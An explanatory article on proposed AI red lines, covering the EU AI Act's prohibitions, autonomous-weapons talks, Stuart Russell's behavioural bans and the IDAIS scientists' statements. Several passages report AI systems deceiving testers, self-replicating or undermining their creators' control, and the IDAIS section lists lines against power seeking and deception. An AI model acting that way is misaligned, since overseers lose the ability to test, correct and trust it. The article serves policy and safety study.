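# Red lines for AI: proposals for internationally agreed prohibitions

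## What an AI red line is, and the bans on uses of AI

An AI red line is a prohibition, meant to hold in all circumstances, on a use of artificial intelligence or a behaviour of an AI system. Regulators usually weigh a technology's benefits against its risks. They allow a medicine or a car onto the market with some risk because the benefits are large, and they make the manufacturer reduce that risk. People who propose a red line claim that no benefit would be large enough to justify the use or behaviour it prohibits.

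The term "red line" entered European AI policy in 2018 and 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission tried to list such prohibitions. Since then, lawmakers have banned particular uses of AI by people and organisations. Scientists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have argued for banning certain actions by AI systems themselves. Companies and governments have tried to set risk levels above which nobody should release a model. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The bans on uses came first and have made the most progress in law.

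### Uses and behaviours

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI distinguish unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A use red line restricts what people may do with AI, and their example is the EU's limits on AI video surveillance. A behavioural red line restricts what the system itself may do, whether or not anybody asked for it. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) must not spy on people through a webcam, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. Suppose someone asks an agent to set up a call with a colleague as soon as she is free, and the agent switches on her camera to check. The person who made the request intended nothing improper, so it would be hard to say who had broken a law against using AI to spy, but a behavioural red line would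 prohibit what the agent did.

The distinction also affects when a government can step in. A use happens after the tool has left the maker's hands, and an inspector can't tell in advance whether face-matching software will be used to find a kidnapped child or to track people at a demonstration. Governments therefore tend to police uses ex post, as they do most human conduct, by forbidding the act and punishing whoever commits it. A behaviour belongs to the system, so engineers can design against it and test for it before release. This allows governments to set ex ante rules, which a developer has to satisfy before releasing the system. The Forum's paper mentions registration, licensing and certification, possibly with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application. It would keep penalties as well, with the balance between the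 two approaches depending on how bad the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

The same authors want a red line to be clear enough to measure, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply in all contexts, places and times. Bans on uses of AI tend to have trouble meeting the last requirement, because whether a use is wrong often depends on the setting, and legislators who take the setting into account end up writing exceptions.

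### The lines that fell out of the EU's ethics guidelines

The EU first tried to set red lines for AI in an ethics document, but they were dropped during drafting. The European Commission had appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and then advise on policy and investment. March 2019 slides by one member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, hosted by the European Parliament, list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, counts lobbying associations as well as companies and puts industry's share at 26 members, half the group.

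Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In an op-ed that April for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger also named AI that people can no longer understand and control.

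According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term from the entire document. The final text of April 2019 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "concerns", and to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document. In his slides, Metzinger identifies one remnant, an admission that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, in which she named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Anyone can verify the deletion in the published guidelines, but the claims about who pushed for it, and why, rest on the testimony of two members who were unhappy with the result.

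Members from outside industry also pressed for a cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems so intelligent that they become independent of people. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. It was removed, but a footnote remains in which the members say that many of them found such risks unrealistic. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought this was no reason to ignore them.

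He called the wider pattern "ethics washing", which he defined as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In his view, a longer debate gives companies more time to run their business models undisturbed. He saw ethics washing in company guidelines, in government commissions, and in the AI ethics centre that the Technical University of Munich set up in 2019 with $7.5 million from Facebook. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that the centre had no obligation towards Facebook and that the outcome is what counts for ethics, even where a company's motives are doubtful.

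Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, partly corroborated his account in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). He shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed that industry was using ethical debate to buy time. He was a friendly witness, so his agreement adds more to the diagnosis than to the evidence about who deleted what. Stamboliev and Christiaens, who were outside the process, analysed the guidelines closely in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (2024). They concluded that "trustworthy AI" was deliberately left open so that lawyers, ethicists and industry could all accept it, and that industry's demands took precedence over ethics in the resulting alliance. They still saw some point in the exercise, and they treat the guidelines as the political forerunner of the EU's later legislation.

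Metzinger also saw some value in the guidelines. In extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject, and says the United States and China had nothing comparable. He wanted binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate laws to follow. If the guidelines were a delaying tactic, they delayed the law by a few years at most. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act, which includes a list of prohibitions, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

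### What Article 5 prohibits

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 5 lists the practices in the top category, "unacceptable". The original eight prohibitions, in plain words, cover:

- AI that influences people below the level of their awareness, or through deliberate manipulation or deception, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.
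- AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again where significant harm results or is likely.
- Social scoring, meaning the rating of people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. Companies fall under this ban as well as governments.
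- Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.
- Building or enlarging face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or from security cameras.
- Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
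- Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired biometric dataset remains legal, including in police work.
- Live biometric identification of people at a distance, by police, in public places. Police may do it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law has to allow it, and a judge or an independent authority has to authorise it, in urgent cases after the search has begun.

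Only the ban on scraping faces has no exception or condition about harm. Most of the bans on the list don't meet the strict definition of a red line, and the police exceptions in particular look like the result of trade-offs. The list could also be read more favorably, as the work of legislators who considered the trade-offs first and then defined each prohibition narrowly enough that it could be absolute. Which reading fits will depend on how broadly police and courts interpret the exceptions.

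The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the terms mean. The Commission first reviewed the list in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), where it took the view that the most harmful therapy chatbots and the worst addictive designs may already fall under the first two bans. Most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to a public consultation wanted additions. Several asked for a wider ban on emotion recognition, for instance to cover migration. The Commission answered that it lacked evidence that the lighter rules for "high-risk" systems were failing there. One member state proposed banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission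 thought other EU law probably covered it.

### The 2026 additions

The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a law that mostly postpones and simplifies other parts of the Act, nevertheless added two prohibitions to the list. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Council and the Parliament each introduced a version during the negotiations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The first ban excludes cartoons and physically impossible depictions because they are not realistic. In exceptional cases, doctors may use such systems to treat a patient who is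 unable to consent. The second ban allows a defence where national law gives a right to handle child sexual abuse material, which covers criminal investigations and the testing of a system's safeguards. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The wording of the new rules bears on the distinction between uses and behaviours. A person who uses an AI system breaks the rules only by using it for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output does not count. This is an ordinary use red line. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rules if the system is intended to make the material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the company built the system and the company has not put in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's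 preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The developer of a general image generator therefore has to engineer against a forbidden output before release, even though nobody at the company wants that output. The rule stops short of licensing because no authority has to approve the system first, but in substance it is close to the behavioural red line described in the Forum's publication.

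### Enforcement so far

The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. In March 2026 researchers at the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted national contact points for only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had its own powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the lawyer Luiza Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. No authority seems to have imposed a fine under Article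 5 in the first four months of enforcement.

This law follows Metzinger's list only in part. It bans citizen scoring, and more broadly than his proposal required, since the ban also covers private companies. It partly bans face recognition. Police may not scan a crowd live outside the exceptions, but they may run recorded footage through face recognition under the rules for high-risk systems. Instead of banning AI in disguise, the law requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

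The Act never prohibited AI that people can no longer understand or control, which was on Metzinger's list. Its nearest provision is a requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, which the omnibus postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. That requirement manages a risk without forbidding anything outright, and it does not address the loss of control that Metzinger had in mind. Advocates of behavioural red lines later took up that part of his list.

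The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. For over a decade, the main venue for discussing a prohibition on these weapons has been Geneva.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach. States would ban systems whose effects a user cannot adequately predict or control. The version that the International Committee of the Red Cross put forward in 2021 would also ban systems that target people. States would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and by requiring that a person be able to supervise and intervene. Both tiers are based on the idea of meaningful human control, which means that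 a person, and not only a machine, should decide to use force and answer for it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement of this kind by 2026.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They doubt that software can make such judgements, and when it makes them badly, nobody may be clearly to blame. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups also want rules before these weapons become too common to regulate easily. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), although no army has yet deployed them widely.

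On the other side, the United States argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Both the United States and Russia have maintained that the existing laws of war are enough. The leading developers of autonomous weapons are also rivals that want fewer restrictions. A state that gave up these weapons would struggle to check that its opponents had done the same, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

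The point about accuracy is an argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier proposal would allow accurate ones under human supervision, subject to regulation. The appeal to existing law is harder to answer, because it is already illegal to use a weapon among civilians if it cannot distinguish them from soldiers. A treaty would add an agreement in advance about which weapons cannot make that distinction, whereas at present each army judges its own.

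Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which The News International carried. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

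People who followed the talks disagree about whether the new mandate starts the drafting or only extends discussions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would see it less positively. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said that states had settled for a 14th year of talks. The sceptics have some support, because in 2023 the same states gave their experts a very similar mandate to the one they have given three years later. It asked them to formulate the elements of an instrument, also without prejudging its legal nature. Under the consensus rule, any country can block the text the experts produce.

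## The case for banning AI behaviours, from Stuart Russell to the scientists' dialogues

Stuart Russell supports a ban on machines that decide to kill people, but he told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a general ban looked politically difficult. Most of his testimony concerned commercial AI, according to the text in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), published by his research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He proposed requiring companies to withdraw an AI system from the market at once, and perhaps pay a fine, if it copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people. He also wanted to remove systems that give guidance on making biological and chemical weapons. That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science, UC Berkeley*, Russell (2023) added leaking classified information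 to the list and called such limits "red lines".

### Proof before release

Russell wants governments to regulate AI as they already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, where the maker has to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. AI companies had no such duty in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had agreed that summer to voluntary safety rules brokered by the Biden administration. Russell pointed out that the commitment listed several unacceptable behaviours but only obliged the companies to "give significant attention" to them. Google said that self-regulation was not enough, but it wanted rules that were proportionate to the risks and left room for innovation, whereas Russell's red lines would not be weighed against innovation.

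"Safe" is too general a requirement for a regulator to impose on a model, and its meaning depends on the setting. Russell also admitted that nobody could write a criterion that would pick out only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He therefore suggested starting with behaviours that are obviously unacceptable and fairly easy to define. He called avoiding these behaviours necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a system that avoids all of them could still do harm.

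Developers train current models, which are neural networks, by making an enormous number of small adjustments to billions or trillions of numbers. Russell told the senators that the inner workings of the result are largely impossible to understand. A developer can therefore report that a model behaved well in tests, but cannot say with high confidence that it will never copy itself. Russell expects that a rule requiring such confidence would change what companies build.

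In a talk the following year, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) contrasted making AI safe with making safe AI. Making AI safe means taking a finished system and looking for ways to restrain it, which he compared to making an alien spaceship harmless after it has landed. To make safe AI, engineers would build systems from parts they understand, so that they could analyse the whole as they analyse an aeroplane. He also described systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, and systems whose only task is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He conceded that no such system was ready to replace ChatGPT.

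### Could any current model comply?

Russell says companies have chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He says they use this to argue against regulation, claiming that they could not comply and that China would then take over the world. In the 2024 talk he answered with a story about an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders lobby Congress until the rules disappear. Russell's point is that the breeders caused the problem by choosing birds. He had been blunter with the Senate, saying "so be it" if a provider cannot show that its system meets the criteria.

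The difficulty of complying is intentional. Russell and his co-authors wrote in their World Economic Forum article that a red line should require more than a simple filter on a model's outputs, because otherwise it would not improve safety engineering.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the rule is unfair, but it does not settle whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If applied strictly, the rule would keep today's leading models off the market until developers found another way to build them, and nobody knows how long that would take. A country that adopted the rule alone would go without these models while its rivals carried on. Russell replies that every state benefits from keeping AI under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

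The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. Regulators license drugs on the results of trials, sometimes when nobody fully understands how the drug works, so perhaps enough testing should do for AI as well. Russell's best evidence against this is his group's finding that an average human Go player could beat programs rated far above the best human players by using an unusual but legal style of play. The programs' good results against normal opponents had not ruled out a basic flaw. Language models have millions of users, some of whom search for such flaws, and a model that could deceive its testers might pass a trial and misbehave later.

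How strict the rule is depends on what counts as proof. Russell sometimes writes of "proof" and sometimes of "high confidence statements", and the Forum text calls formal proof the gold standard but accepts that other approaches are possible. A regulator who required a very low probability of failure would be asking for less than mathematical certainty, but probably still for more than testing alone can support.

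To stop people who ignore the law, Russell would put a safety check in computer hardware. He thinks it is essentially impossible to police the spread of software, whereas only a few factories in the world can make high-end hardware. A computer would run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety. Computer scientists developed this method, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s, but industry has not widely adopted it. Russell said the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. It also requires safety proofs that developers cannot yet supply.

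### Three tests of a good red line

The Forum's paper sets three requirements for a red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. It gives nine examples of behaviours that a red line could cover, but stresses that it does not necessarily advocate putting them into regulation.

Self-replication comes closest to passing all three tests. A regulator can define it as a system making a working copy of itself without permission. The definition has to mention permission because companies routinely run many copies of a model. The behaviour is unacceptable because an unnoticed copy may keep running after the operators shut down the original. It is also hard to think of a country or industry that would need an exception.

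A ban on impersonating humans is fairly clear too, since a system either discloses that it is a machine or does not. Its proponents cite fraud, manipulation and emotional harm. But by their own standard a violation should be a severe harm, and a restaurant-booking assistant that does not disclose that it is software does very little harm. Some people would also want exceptions, such as one for a police chatbot that poses as a child to catch abusers. An ordinary duty to disclose, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, seems to suit this behaviour better than a prohibition meant to hold everywhere.

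Advice on weapons of mass destruction has the opposite problem. Hardly anyone in any country would defend it, but the authors concede that it is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The same explanation of how a virus enters a cell may help a medical student with an exam and an expert with a weapon. A developer who blocked everything that might help the expert would also block much biology teaching.

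Several of the other examples have similar problems, so the tests are useful mainly for shortening the list. Defamation and discrimination law differs between countries, as the authors acknowledge, and their ban on physical attacks includes a possible exception for authorised military use. The remaining examples are breaking into computer systems, unauthorised surveillance and disclosing private information.

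In 2026 Russell put more emphasis on evidence that the danger was already present. Speaking in Paris in February, he asked his audience to imagine that the world had set up tests for advanced AI, and that the systems had failed them all and behaved dangerously. He meant this as a description of the present, and spoke of "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*. At the AI summit in Delhi the same month, he stressed that harms from AI cross borders and need coordinated governance, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. He had sought such coordination since 2023 through meetings with scientists from China and the West.

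### The first dialogue and the Beijing red lines

Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. His co-conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

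CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, who asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also recommended "clear red lines", but did not specify what these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell's Senate testimony had asked for this only before release.

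They did so at the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, as a list that later meetings could extend:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities.
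- **Power seeking.** It must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** It must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and it must not breach the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- **Cyberattacks.** It must not be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
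- **Deception.** It must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The wording is stricter than the Forum's in that the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, so a model could break them without ever doing anything wrong. This suits a test before release, because an examiner can look for the ability without waiting for the act. But a model with excellent programming skills might also fall under the ban because of what other people could do with it. The line on replication still allows recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, as long as people approve and assist. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are matters of degree, and the signatories left it to later work to set the limits.

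The line on deception protects the other four, because a model that crossed it could pass the tests for the rest.

To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would check each country's rules against them. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets, which would give governments a reason to regulate. The plan works only if the largest markets are willing to exclude one another's products. The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a figure they had first proposed at Ditchley Park.

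They accepted "rigorous empirical evaluations" as one way for a developer to meet the burden of proof, alongside quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. This made the rule more practical than Russell's version, but it weakened the pressure on companies to change how they build AI, since they already test finished models.

### Venice and Shanghai

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' September meeting in Venice, states that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee the safety of advanced systems. Its main argument is that AI safety is a public good. People benefit from a public good, such as a lighthouse, whether or not they paid for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Loss of control over an AI system, or its use by terrorists, could harm every country, so every country gains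 when any developer prevents it. The signatories concluded that states should fund safety together and cooperate on it even while they compete over AI capabilities. Safety and capabilities may be hard to separate in practice, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

One of their three proposals was for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, warning signs that trigger action, and plans for a catastrophe.

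A safety assurance framework would require developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. It would rely on early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a quantitative safety case, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release.

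The last proposal was for global funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification, so that states could eventually check claims made by companies and by other states. Possible methods include audits and mechanisms built into AI chips.

By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories thought deception was already happening. They stated that some AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They asked for measures to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control. Developers would have to evaluate safety rigorously, including by trying to make models misbehave, and monitor models before and after release. States would agree on "global verifiable red lines", and an international body would coordinate standards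 and verification. Researchers would work on systems that are safe by design, which is Russell's original aim. The word "verifiable" was the new element, since the signatories in Beijing had said much less about how one state could check another.

### Who signed, and what came next

The statements have no legal force. Their authority comes from the signatories, who include leading AI researchers from China and the West. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, signed in Beijing and Venice, and again in Shanghai with more than 20 others, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

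Industry took part unevenly. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. The organisers list nobody affiliated with OpenAI, Google or Meta among the signatories of the first three statements. Some signatories worked for public bodies, such as Singapore's media and technology regulator, but no government is a party to the statements.

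The scientists took their proposals to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the hosts' account, since FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran the project that hosted the meeting. The officials do not appear to have promised anything.

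A fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four original conveners signed the resulting declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), deals mainly with people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It treats loss of control as a future risk and does not mention red lines. The signatories expected that, within a year, groups or individuals with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state.

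The signatories' remedy was also more modest than a prohibition. They wanted governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and its wider release would be held back, though not necessarily forever, while others fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The signatories wanted the thresholds set in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

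## Who should set the limits, companies or an international agreement

AI companies had made voluntary promises about dangerous models well before the scientists in London asked for a legal compact. The best-known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul in May 2024. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

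The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, reports in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and the government reports that more organisations had joined by February that year.

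A threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line because the company may cross it once its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development of a model with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The scientists' Beijing red line on cyberattacks has no exception for safeguards.

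Governments also made commitments in Seoul. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a general declaration on cooperation, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement that promised work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

### The case for and against company limits

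Developers know their systems best. They can test a model during training and quickly rewrite a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Diplomats usually move far more slowly, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show. Setting a threshold also takes judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares it to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave.

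Critics object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", in the words of AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). When a company's new model comes close to a threshold, the company has to use tests it chose itself to decide whether to delay a product while its rivals carry on. Companies also define dangerous capabilities differently, so one might release a model that another would hold back. They can loosen their thresholds as quickly as they can tighten them.

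The companies have a better record on publishing thresholds than on promising to stop. Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published frameworks. Outsiders cannot easily check a promise to stop, because they mostly depend on the company for information about its unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and critics cited the decision against the company in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

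Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. *When AI Builds Itself*, its report that June on recursive self-improvement, took a similar view. According to EM360Tech, the company believed a meaningful slowdown would have to include several well-resourced developers in several countries, with clear terms for when it starts and ends and who checks compliance. Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It urged other developers to help build a multilateral system of control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

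Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would not stop the others. But the Seoul promise made no exception for developers whose rivals carry on. Every developer could make Anthropic's argument, and then none would pause. In November the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticized Anthropic for pursuing the technology it had warned about (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

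Anthropic kept other limits under pressure. Its $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the company refused to drop those restrictions. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their own employers to uphold the same limits, according to the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. These limits applied to how AI is used, and keeping them put a contract at risk. A company that paused development for a long time could lose its place among the leading developers, and probably none of them will accept that alone. If so, a limit on development needs an agreement that also covers competitors.

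### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners asked governments for such an agreement five months before Anthropic changed its policy. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), Stuart Russell's research group CHAI, and The Future Society, which advises governments on AI. They had 20 partner organisations, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

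The signatories urge governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the agreement to build on voluntary company commitments and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the end of July 2026 the totals had passed 300 people and 90 organisations. All four scientists who convened the first international dialogue signed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, also signed, but only as individuals. Of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments, only Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation.

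The organisers give examples of lines that governments could adopt. Their use red lines would prohibit:

- leaving decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking that they are dealing with a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
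- manipulating whole populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts.

The organisers' behavioural red lines cover systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, or that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of them. They also cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers word most of these as bans on developing or deploying such a system, so that courts can penalise the people or companies responsible.

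The campaign does not endorse any of these lines, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped it attract signatories, because people could sign without agreeing to any particular ban. It also meant that governments had no draft to accept or reject, and had only 15 months to write one.

The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at each of their workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence that people could agree on a list, but all six are among the campaign's own examples, which participants may well have read.

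The organisers want a treaty with three parts, each taking over a job that companies now do for themselves. A list of prohibitions would set the limits. Auditable verification, meaning checks by someone other than the developer or state concerned, would establish whether developers keep to them. An independent body set up by the member states would oversee the treaty. National governments would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations.

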